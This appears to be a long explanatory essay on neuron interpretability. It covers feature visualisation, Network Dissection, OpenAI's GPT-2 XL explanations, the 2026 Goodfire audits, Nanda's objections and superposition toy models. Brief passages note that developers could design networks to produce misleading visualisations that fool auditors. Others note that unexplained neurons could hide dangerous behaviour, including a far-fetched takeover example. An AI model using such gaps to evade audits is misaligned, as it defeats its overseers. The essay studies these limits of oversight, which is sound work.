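"No" means that the knowledge isn't enough for a guarantee, though it may narrow the possibilities. For convex functions, the unavoidable error may be as low as a quarter of the range. A limit on the rate of change helps if it is strict enough. F and G both rise at a rate of 2. If we knew that the rate never exceeded 1, only a straight line could get from 0 to 1, and we could predict every value.

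The images that most and least activate a neuron don't determine its response to other images, even when the neuron computes a weighted sum of two inputs, which is about the simplest function it could compute. For example, a neuron might receive two pixels and compute a·x₁ + (1 − a)(1 − x₂), with a between 0 and 1. Whatever the value of a, its activation is highest when the first pixel is white and the second black, and lowest when they are the other way round. But when both pixels are white, the activation equals a, which could be 0.1 or 0.9. As with the 3 by 3 edge detector, a different limit on the pixel values would help, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could make such functions predictable.

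### How much the theorem applies to trained networks

The guarantee is demanding because a single function in the class, at a single input, is enough to make a decoder fail. The theorem doesn't estimate how often that happens. Someone who drew a straight line between the extremes of F or G would be wrong by 0.5 at mid-grey but by only 0.25 on average, compared with 0.375 for someone who always answered 0.5. A steeper function could make the straight line fail too, but real neurons may seldom respond so steeply.

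The problem affects top-activating photographs as well as optimised images because, as Geirhos and colleagues say, two functions can share their five or ten highest points and behave very differently close to them. Without assumptions about a function, no finite number of tests can guarantee its next value. People still learn about the world from finite numbers of tests because most things they study are more regular than an arbitrary function.

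The networks that researchers study have also learned from photographs, so they are not arbitrary functions. The theorem covers trained networks, but in a very broad sense that includes any function that is the best possible answer for some set of training data, even invented data. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are so simple that ordinary training could easily produce them. But they leave open how likely this is with realistic data, since answering that would require solving some large problems in the theory of learning.

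In the experiments, people who saw optimised images did better than chance at choosing between two photographs, which suggests that InceptionV1's neurons are not the worst case. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows a person's guesses to suit a particular neuron. Geirhos and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance which neurons those guesses will suit.

The theory suggests that simpler neurons should be easier to interpret. To test this, the researchers took 84 InceptionV1 neurons with known human scores, started from photographs that strongly activated them, and optimised the photographs further. They measured the angle by which the gradient turned from one step to the next, which would be zero for a perfectly linear neuron. They found what they call preliminary evidence that people do better on neurons whose gradient turns less in the first few steps, with a rank correlation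 of −0.36 between angle and score. The correlation weakened when they included more steps, and another measure of linearity showed no relation to the scores.

Geirhos's similarity check is better evidence about real networks than the theorem, because it uses a network that nobody designed to make visualisation fail. But it covers only one network, one visualisation method and neurons in the last layer. An image for a neuron in the middle of the network passes through fewer layers, so the optimisation has less opportunity to find unusual ways of activating the neuron. Geirhos and colleagues chose the last layer because they knew what its neurons should respond to. They accept that other networks might give different results.

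### Using the images to form a guess or to test one

Careful researchers rarely rely on an optimised image alone. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding without other tools. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) combined optimised images with photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest observed activation. For curve detectors, it also used artificial drawings of curves.

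Photographs from the intermediate intervals provide the information that the theorem shows is missing. In the one-pixel example, one measurement at mid-grey is enough to tell F from G.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining methods too. They advise researchers to use feature visualisation for exploratory work, where the image suggests what a neuron might detect, but not for confirmatory work, where it counts as evidence that the suggestion is right. Cammarata's V-shape account of unit 55 began as exploration, and more optimised images containing V shapes would do little to confirm it. The case for the curve detectors is stronger because it also rests on photographs, drawings and weights.

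The distinction matters even more when the people who trained a network have something to hide. They can design it to produce misleading visualisations, so a regulator could not rely on these images to audit someone else's model.

### Newer methods and the check

Geirhos and colleagues asked anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run it through their check. VITAL (2025) and EnergyDPS (2026) both aim to make images closer to photographs, but their main evaluations don't include the check.

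Görgün and colleagues tested how networks respond to VITAL's images for label neurons. A ResNet-50 gave these images the intended label 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 29.4 per cent for MACO and 21.3 per cent for a version of the 2017 method. They also measured the distance between optimised images and photographs in the second-to-last layer. On a standard score where lower is better, VITAL scored 59, MACO 361 and the older method 422. These improvements are large, but they were measured at the end of the network, where even the older images had come closest to photographs in Geirhos's check. It is still unclear what happens in the earlier layers.

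VITAL might do well on this check, but that would be partly by design, since the method already matches activations in several layers to those of real photographs. It could still do badly, because the check also takes into account the positions of the activations, which VITAL ignores.

The measure most similar to the check is the "plausibility score" that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses to evaluate MACO. It measures how much an optimised image differs from photographs of its label in the network's intermediate layers. *Sparks of Explainability* also presents two other scores and warns that none of the three is sufficient alone.

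Zhou and colleagues evaluated EnergyDPS using human and AI raters and two programs that rate picture quality without reference to the network under study. Researchers would have to adapt the check for these images, because the sparse-autoencoder features they visualise have no labels and so no ready-made set of matching photographs. They could instead use photographs that activate the feature at various strengths. Images from a diffusion model would probably score well because they look like photographs, but the cow on the grass probably would too.

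## How many neurons match one concept

The published share of neurons that match one concept ranges from 1.7 per cent in a language model to 99 or 100 per cent in the last layer of an image network. Differences between networks can't fully explain this range, because two counts of the same language model gave 1.7 and about 70 per cent. Anyone counting must decide which concepts to allow, how closely a neuron must follow one of them, which inputs to use, and whether a second, weaker response rules out a match.

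### Labelled regions in photographs

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched neurons to concepts automatically. They assembled Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to particular pixels, so the collection records where in a photograph the lamp is. For each channel, the method has these steps:

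1. Run every photograph through the network and record the channel's map.
2. Find the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and mark the area above that level.
4. Compare the marked area with the labelled region for every concept, over the whole collection.
5. Give the channel the label with the best overlap, provided that the overlap is above 0.04.

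The overlap score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them)

The score is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap, so 0.04 is a low threshold. Suppose a channel's marked area and the lamps each cover 1,000 pixels over the whole collection. If they share 77 pixels, together they cover 1,923, and the score is 77/1,923, just over 0.04. The channel counts as a lamp detector, although 92 per cent of its marked area lies outside lamps and it misses 92 per cent of the lamp pixels.

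That is still much better than chance. If the collection had 200,000 pixels, two randomly placed areas of 1,000 pixels would share about 5. So a pass is decent evidence that the channel has something to do with lamps, but very weak evidence that it responds only to lamps.

The same threshold can be too strict for a concept that fills a lot of the picture. A channel's marked area is always about 0.5 per cent of the total. If a concept covers 20 per cent, a channel that fires only on that concept scores at most 0.5/20, or 0.025, and fails.

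A channel with two meanings can easily pass the threshold. If half of its 1,000 marked pixels fall on cats and half on cars, and each of those concepts covers 1,000 pixels, it scores 500/1,500, or 0.33, for both. Bau and colleagues knew that a channel could match several concepts, but counted only its best label. They show one channel in a GoogLeNet trained on places that fires on horses and dogs, and another that fires on white ellipsoids and jets. Their totals therefore count every channel that matches at least one listed concept, whether or not it is monosemantic. The totals also depend on the threshold, although Bau and colleagues found that changing it did not affect the ranking of networks.

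### Concepts missing from the list

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise places, whose channels people had already described. Raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The last column below is the share of all channels that had both an agreed human description and a fitting automatic label, calculated by multiplying the previous two columns.

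| Layer | Channels with an agreed human description | Automatic label fits (share of those) | Share of all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 54% |

In the first layer, 59 per cent of neurons match one concept if the concepts come from people's own descriptions, but only 22 per cent do if they come from Broden's list. A second group of raters accepted 82 per cent of the human descriptions of the 57 first-layer channels, against 37 per cent of the automatic labels. Broden's list often had no word for patterns that people could describe.

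Broden's labels are English words, and the researchers merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left leg" and "right leg". The list therefore can't distinguish a neuron for dogs' heads facing left from one for heads facing right, and it has no label for fine detail beside a smooth area. A label can also be too specific. The best automatic label was "crosswalk" for a channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines", and "chequered" for one that a person had described as "windows".

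The human figures have weaknesses too. A phrase passes if it describes most of 15 patches, so "cats" would pass for a channel whose patches show nine cats and six cars. All 15 patches also come from the very top of the channel's activation range.

### Different rankings from different measures

When Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several networks, ResNet matched the most distinct concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. On the automated version of the Tübingen task, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) had the highest average. These results need not conflict, because Network Dissection counts how many different labels a layer covers, while the Tübingen score is an average over neurons and needs no labels.

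A layer with more channels has more chances to match concepts. If 64 of 256 channels in one layer each matched a different concept, and 256 of 2,048 did so in another, the second layer would match four times as many concepts but with a smaller share of its channels (12.5 per cent against 25). Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width directly by enlarging AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 channels to 768, along with some changes to the layers after it. The wider layer matched many more concepts. Further increases to 1,024 and 2,048 channels did not add a significant number of new concepts, perhaps because the network already matched all the listed concepts that help it recognise places.

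The training task also matters. Networks trained on places matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet's objects, presumably because a kitchen is easier to recognise if you can detect a stove and a sink. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

The count also depends on training choices that barely affect accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, left AlexNet's accuracy at about 50 per cent but significantly reduced the number of matched concepts. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, the network developed more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Three runs with different random starting weights gave similar totals. (Random combinations of the channels in one layer matched far fewer concepts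 than the channels themselves did, which bears on whether neurons are the right things to count.)

### GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons

Text has no equivalent of an outlined lamp, and a fixed list would miss most of what a language model could learn. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) replaced the list with GPT-4, which could write any short description it liked. The subject was GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. For each neuron, the system did the following:

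1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation on every token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some other passages, and guessed the activation on each token.
3. A program compared the guesses with the real activations.

The score is based on the correlation between guessed and real activations, so a useless explanation scores about 0. The test passages included both random ones and ones that strongly activate the neuron. Of the 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7 per cent) scored above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 means that the guesses account for about half of the variation in the real activations, because that share is the square of the correlation. More than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. OpenAI says that most of these were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones well.

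A score above 0.7 doesn't mean that a neuron has one concept. Two invented neurons, tested on 1,000 tokens each, show how far apart the two things can be:

| Neuron | Where it fires | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Equally strongly on 10 words for weather and 10 words for shoes | "Words for weather" | 0.70 |
| U | On 20 words for boats: 4 with activation 10, 16 with activation 1 | "Words for boats" | 0.61 |

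T just passes, with an unrounded score of 0.704, even though its explanation leaves out one of its two unrelated meanings. U fires only for boats, and its explanation is correct. It fails because the explanation doesn't specify which boats activate it most, so GPT-4 predicts the same activation for all 20.

The 1.7 per cent is therefore the share of neurons for which this system wrote a short explanation that predicted the neuron's activity well. OpenAI says a failure could mean that the neuron mixes concepts, that it has one concept with no name, or that GPT-4 described it badly. It also reports that larger explainer models scored better, that GPT-4 still did worse than humans, and that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. So one could expect better tools to raise the figure, even though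 GPT-2 XL would stay the same.

### Descriptions for every neuron

Later systems made descriptions cheaper and better. The research group Transluce produced descriptions for all 458,752 neurons in the multilayer perceptrons of Llama-3.1-8B, the parts of the model that contain neurons in the usual sense. Its method samples a varied pool of candidate descriptions for each neuron and keeps the one that a specially trained scorer rates highest. Because the method describes every neuron, including those with no single meaning, a neuron can have a description without matching one concept.

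*NeuronScope* (2026) criticises earlier methods for giving a single description to a neuron with several meanings, because that description tends to be vague enough to cover them all. A neuron that fires on French recipes and tax law could be described as firing on "formal or instructional text", which would fit most of its firings but would poorly predict when it fires. *NeuronScope* instead repeatedly revises its descriptions in response to how the neuron activates.

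The concept a neuron seems to match can also depend on the choice of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and coauthors, examined the sentences that most activated a neuron in each of several datasets, including Quora questions, Wikipedia articles and books. The top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences from another dataset had a different and equally obvious one.

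For example, a neuron that responds to lists of short items might look like a detector of football squads in a sports archive and a detector of ingredients in a cookbook. A researcher with only one of these collections would count it as monosemantic but get the concept wrong. Someone with both might call it polysemantic, or might notice that it responds to lists. Bolukbasi and his coauthors concluded that the neurons they studied appear to encode simple concepts but actually encode something far more complex. They recommend testing any description on several datasets, which would lower some counts of monosemantic neurons and correct the labels used in others.

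### The audits of October 2026

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives much higher figures. He and his colleagues had found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data, he now puts the share of easily interpreted neurons at 99 to 100 per cent. The two counts don't contradict each other, because they describe different versions of the network.

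thezvi quotes the essay's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. About 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata says the results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters (adjustable numbers), such as Kimi K3, and in both dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some groups of them.

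He also went back to GPT-2 XL. From a random sample of 500 neurons, he estimates that about 70 per cent have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times.

The Qwen figure is a percentage of poles, while the GPT-2 XL figure is a percentage of neurons. A neuron that is strongly positive on French text and strongly negative on sports scores has one job at each pole, so it adds two successes to a count of poles. In a count of neurons, it could reasonably be counted as one neuron with two meanings. If 90 per cent of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one job in only 81 per cent of neurons, and even these neurons may have two jobs each. The choice of unit hardly matters in GPT-2 XL, whose neurons can't go far below zero, but it makes the rise from 70 to 90 per cent hard to interpret.

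Cammarata thinks that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. OpenAI found in 2023 that its method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers were harder to explain. Both could be right. Cammarata's neuron for a bargain that turns out better than the expensive option is narrow and easy to recognise once someone has described it, but a weaker explainer might have called it "positive product reviews" and scored badly.

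Goodfire, where Cammarata works, has a commercial interest in these claims because its business is interpretability, and investors and customers have more reason to pay if neural networks are readable. The text of Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), unlike its headline, says the company raised $150 million in February, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, partly to build the next version of its core product. This interest makes outside checks of the audits more valuable, especially where the result depends on someone's judgement, though it doesn't make the audits wrong. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, warned that the findings were unverified and had not been peer reviewed.

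### From 1.7 to 70 per cent on the same model

GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the increase from 1.7 to 70 per cent has to come from the explanations or the way of counting. The two studies differ on nearly every point:

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | All 307,200 | A random sample of 500 |
| Question | Does a short explanation predict the activations? | Does the neuron have one main meaning? |
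| Who explains | GPT-4 | Cammarata, with newer AI tools |
| What counts as success | A score above 0.7 | One meaning that is the main one |
| A second meaning | Lowers the score | Allowed if it is minor |

The number of neurons sampled matters least. A result of 70 per cent from 500 randomly drawn neurons has a usual margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

The change of question matters a great deal. The invented neuron U has one meaning and would count in 2026, but it fails the 2023 test because its explanation can't predict how strongly it fires. Real activations vary a lot in strength, so many real neurons could also count in 2026 but fail the 2023 test.

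The change of explainer is the most encouraging part of the comparison, because any increase it caused would be real progress in understanding the same neurons. OpenAI had already found that more capable explainers produced higher-scoring explanations, and newer tools can decode a web address or translate Bengali before labelling a neuron uninterpretable.

The standard for success has the opposite effect. A computed score above 0.7 is a fixed threshold, though a crude one. Under the "one main meaning" standard, the observer decides how broad the main meaning is and can set aside firings that don't fit it. Neuron T would fail if its two meanings were equally common, but if 14 of its 20 firings were for weather, an observer could call weather its main meaning.

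A fair comparison would score the 2026 descriptions of the 500 neurons by the 2023 method. At the old rate, 8 or 9 would pass. If 300 passed, most of the increase would come from better descriptions, but if 20 passed, most would come from the new definition of success. thezvi warns that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, which some readers took as the headline result, is not a like-for-like comparison either. It also involves a different model.

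### Nanda's objections

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and Cammarata's own example shows why the definition matters. During training, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

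Suppose this neuron fires on 100 tokens, of which 70 are in ordinary words with "iy", 20 are in "diy" and 10 are in "do it yourself". An observer who requires one description to fit every firing would not count the neuron as matching one concept, because the letters "iy" cover only 90 of the tokens. An observer who requires only a main meaning, or who accepts a chain of related meanings as one concept, would count it. If many neurons have related meanings like these, the choice of standard could move the share that match one concept from well below 90 per cent to nearly 100.

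Cammarata's answer, in the passages that thezvi quotes, is that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as having a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. He also says that calling a neuron polysemantic often means that the observer hasn't yet found a good explanation for it. A 30 October revision of the essay takes a similar view of the V-shape neuron. Head Topics reports that the revised text accepts that the neuron detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

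Nanda can count three meanings in a neuron and Cammarata one group, even if they agree on every input that makes it fire. The remaining question is whether the meanings in a group are more closely related than meanings picked at random. Audits can test this with the same control that unit 55 needs, which is groups that mix examples from several neurons. If people found a "main job with related offshoots" in half of the mixed groups, the 90 per cent would be much weaker evidence that a neuron's meanings are related.

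Nanda's other objection is that we may understand some of what a neuron does but can't easily guarantee that we understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the far-fetched example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The general concern is more plausible, because GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a meaning that depends on a pair may not appear in the description of either neuron.

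In a model with a million neurons and two poles each, the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent amounts to 40,000 to 80,000 poles. For ruling out dangerous behaviour, these may matter more than the poles with clear descriptions.

Cammarata replies that understanding some neurons makes others easier to understand, just as each solved clue in a crossword limits the possible answers to its neighbours. This is a good reason to expect that wrong descriptions will show up as more neurons are described, since a mistaken label for one neuron should clash with the neurons it feeds. But this works best for common behaviour, because a response that occurs once in a hundred million tokens can't reveal a clash until it occurs.

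### What 95 per cent accuracy can mean

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Curt Tigges, Matthew Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata. It moves from judging whether a neuron has one main job to predicting when the neuron fires, a harder and more useful task. It reports that written descriptions predict firing with 95 per cent accuracy. According to one description, which is specific enough for anyone to test, a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model fires on the percent sign after "1" in writing about the wealth of "the 1%".

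How good 95 per cent is depends on the mix of tokens in the test. Suppose that a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, and that the test is balanced, with as many firing tokens as silent ones. A description that is right about 95 per cent of each has an accuracy of 95 per cent. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the neuron fires on 1,000 and is silent on 999,000. The description correctly predicts 950 of the firings, but it also wrongly predicts firing on 5 per cent of the silent tokens, which is 49,950. Its precision, the share of its predicted firings that are real, is

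950 / (950 + 49,950) = 1.9 per cent

So if you used the description to guess when the neuron fires, you would be wrong about 98 times in 100. The same accuracy can also hide a much better description, because it doesn't show where the errors are:

| Correct on firing tokens | Correct on silent tokens | Accuracy on a balanced test | Precision in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
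| 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 1.0% |

If the test used ordinary text instead, 95 per cent accuracy would be poor, because a description that always predicted the neuron would not fire would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Reports of accuracy should also give the share of test tokens on which the neuron fires, and preferably the description's precision on ordinary text.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng proposed a more general way to find weak measures: make an explanation much worse on purpose and see whether its score falls. One check removes half the places where the concept is supposed to occur, and the other adds as many wrong places as there were right ones. They found that many common measures fail at least one check.

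For example, take a neuron that fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens and an explanation that predicts exactly those 100. Every measure below starts at its maximum. The first check leaves 50 correct predictions, and the second adds 100 wrong ones:

| Measure | Half the predictions missing | As many wrong ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision (share of predicted firings that are real) | 100% | 50% |
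| Recall (share of real firings predicted) | 50% | 100% |
| Overlap (IoU) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy hardly changes in either case. Precision does not detect the first kind of damage and recall does not detect the second, while overlap and correlation fall in both cases. By this standard, Network Dissection and OpenAI both used reasonable measures. Network Dissection's low cut-off is a separate problem. So is OpenAI's use of passages that the neuron responds to strongly, because it makes firing more common in the test than in ordinary text.

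Even a sound measure can't detect an error if the test inputs leave out the cases where the description is wrong. Suppose someone describes the neuron for "the 1%" as firing on all percent signs, and tests this on 100 tokens where it fires and 100 silent tokens drawn at random. Most random tokens are words such as "the" and "of", and there may be no percent signs among them. The description would then be right about all 200 tokens. But if a large collection of text contained 1,000 percent signs and the neuron fired on only 50 of them, the description's precision there would be 5 per cent. For the test to catch the mistake, the silent tokens have to include near misses, such as the percent sign in "1% milk".

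## Explanations of why a neuron responds to several things

Nanda and Cammarata could agree on every input that excites a neuron and still disagree about why it responds to all of them. The older explanation, superposition, is that a network has too few neurons for its features, so it packs unrelated features into the same ones. Cammarata, who helped to propose superposition, now thinks a neuron's meanings are usually related, because one grew out of another during training. Other explanations involve neither a shortage of neurons nor one meaning growing out of another. If the packing is arbitrary, knowing one of a neuron's meanings doesn't help researchers find the others, and they have to look for better directions in activation space to study. Researchers can study neurons as they are if the meanings are related, using each meaning to look for the next.

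### Superposition in a toy model

Nobody has a full list of the features that a real network uses, which makes it hard to check whether the network has packed them together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore invented the features themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A small network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

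h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants called biases. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all features and inputs

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 hidden numbers, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, at first in pairs pointing in opposite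 directions. A network with 80 features and 20 hidden numbers followed the same pattern.

These experiments show that superposition can happen in a trained network and that sparsity is the main condition for it. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks that calculated absolute values while their features were in superposition. But the toy networks were trained to recover every feature, whereas an image classifier can discard anything that doesn't help it choose a label. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

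### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features and two hidden numbers. Call the features "cat", "car" and "tulip", and let each be either 0 or 1. The network can store them as three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. The product of an arrow with itself is then 1, and its product with either of the others is −0.5. With all biases at 0, the network recovers the following values for cat, car and tulip:

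| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and tulip | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A cat alone gives the other two features slightly negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the result is exact. When a cat and a car appear together, each cancels half of the other. When all three features appear together, they cancel completely, and the result is the same as for an empty input.

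If each feature is active in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are active is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 3 in 10,000. The alternative is to store cats and cars perfectly, drop tulips, and always give the best constant guess for tulips. With all three features equally important, the total squared errors compare like this:

| How often each feature is active | Clashes per 10,000 inputs | Error if the network drops tulips | Error if it stores all three |
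|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 99 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 280 | 900 | 165 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,625 |

Storing all three features is far better than dropping tulips when the features are rare, and worse when they are common. The better choice also depends on how important each feature is. If tulips were only a hundredth as important as the other two, dropping them would give a slightly lower loss even at a frequency of 1 per cent (0.99 against 1.02), because when all three are stored, a tulip can distort the reading of a cat or a car.

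Larger spaces leave much more room for this. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, two directions drawn at random typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.025 in magnitude, so one active feature barely changes the reading of another. These errors add up, however, and with 100 other features active at full strength, the typical error would be about 0.25.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

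Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget that a network divides among its features. The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

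In their toy model, the error is lowest when the most important features each get a full dimension, less important ones get a share that depends on how much they reduce the error, and the least important get nothing. Sharing becomes more common as inputs become sparser, and it also depends on the architecture. If this explanation is right, a network could contain some neurons that respond to a single feature and others that respond to many, and the single-feature neurons should tend to represent the most important features. That would fit the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which many later neurons use, although researchers didn't choose those neurons at random.

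### What the two neurons respond to

Suppose each of the two hidden numbers in the triangle is the output of a neuron, A or B. What they respond to depends on how the triangle is turned:

| Feature | A | B | A, triangle turned by 30 degrees | B, triangle turned by 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Tulip | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | −1 |

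In the first position, A is positive only for cats and B only for cars. Someone who looked at top-activating examples would find two neurons that each respond to one concept, and the only sign of superposition would be that no neuron seemed to detect tulips. A's negative values also show the superposition, because they are equal for cars and tulips. After the arrows turn, B responds equally to cats and cars, as a typical polysemantic neuron would. Yet the network recovers exactly the same values in both positions, because the angles between the arrows haven't changed.

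The position can be chosen freely because the hidden layer of this toy network has no ReLU of its own. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for layers where something makes the axes special, such as a ReLU that acts on each axis separately. They say such a layer has a privileged basis.

A case with only two features, cat and car, shows the effect more clearly. Two neurons could simply take one each. They could also use axes turned by 45 degrees, so that A is 0.71 × cat + 0.71 × car and B is 0.71 × cat − 0.71 × car. Without a ReLU, the next layer can turn the axes back and lose nothing. With a ReLU on each neuron, the results are:

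| Active features | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Car | 0.71 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 1.41 | 0 |

The last row is twice the second, so any weighted sum in the next layer will give the same result for a cat with a car as for two cars and no cat. This mistake can't happen if each neuron has its own feature. The ReLU therefore creates pressure during training to align features with neurons, but sparsity weakens that pressure because the mistake is harmless if cats and cars never appear together. When Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, they found some neurons with one feature and others with several. Neurons with several features became more common as the features became sparser.

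### Mixing without a shortage

The example of the axes turned by 45 degrees shows that neurons can respond to a mixture of features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, since it had two neurons for two features. In parts of a network without an activation function, such as the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words, there is no reason to expect each axis to match a single feature. One could apply almost any linear transformation to these lists, undo it in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically but has completely different axes. Mixtures found there are therefore evidence of looking along the wrong axes, not of the model having too few dimensions for its features.

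A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated things because later layers use it in combination with others. For example, one neuron might represent "animal" and another "small". Together they distinguish a house cat, a tiger, a toy car and a lorry. The "small" neuron fires for both house cats and toy cars, so someone looking for one neuron per object would call it polysemantic, even though it has a single meaning. A network might keep this arrangement even if it had two spare neurons, enough to give each object its own, because it can then apply what it has learned about small things to a small object it has rarely seen.

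Chance can also put two features in one neuron. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied a toy network much like Elhage's but with more neurons than features. They penalised the sum of the activations, which is smaller when a feature is in one neuron than when it is spread over several. (If a feature is an arrow of length 1, the sum is 1 when the arrow lies along one neuron's axis and about 1.41 when it lies halfway between two.) At the start of training, random weights spread every feature over all the neurons. The neuron that happens to have the largest weight for a feature then tends to become the only one that represents it, and two features can end up in the same neuron.

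If every neuron is equally likely to win each of n features, the expected number of pairs that collide among m neurons is

n(n − 1) / 2m

This is about 5 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons, even though there are 900 more neurons than features. With 10,000 neurons, it is still about 0.5.

Training separates some features that initially share a neuron. If the neuron has positive weights for both features, each feature makes the other appear to be present, and training pushes them apart. If one weight is positive and the other negative, the final ReLU removes the interference, so there is no pressure to separate them. The neurons that still combine two features after training therefore have a positive weight for one and a negative weight for an unrelated one. An audit that counts neurons would classify them as polysemantic, but one that counts the positive and negative poles separately, as Cammarata's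 does for Qwen3-32B, would not classify either pole that way.

### Equal performance, different neurons

If neurons often respond to several features by accident, a different way of training should make this less common without making the network worse. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that it can, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Their networks had to recover 512 features, of which eight were active on average, after the features had been compressed at random into 64 numbers. The networks had a layer of 1,024 neurons between input and output, two for every feature.

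To measure how close a neuron came to responding to only one feature, they activated the features one at a time and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all of them. A neuron with the responses 9, 1, 0 and 0 scores 0.9. They called a neuron monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999, so this neuron would not qualify even though it responds mainly to one feature.

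Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same error but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, most neurons responded to several features. The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, which presumably keep them inactive when other features cause only faint interference.

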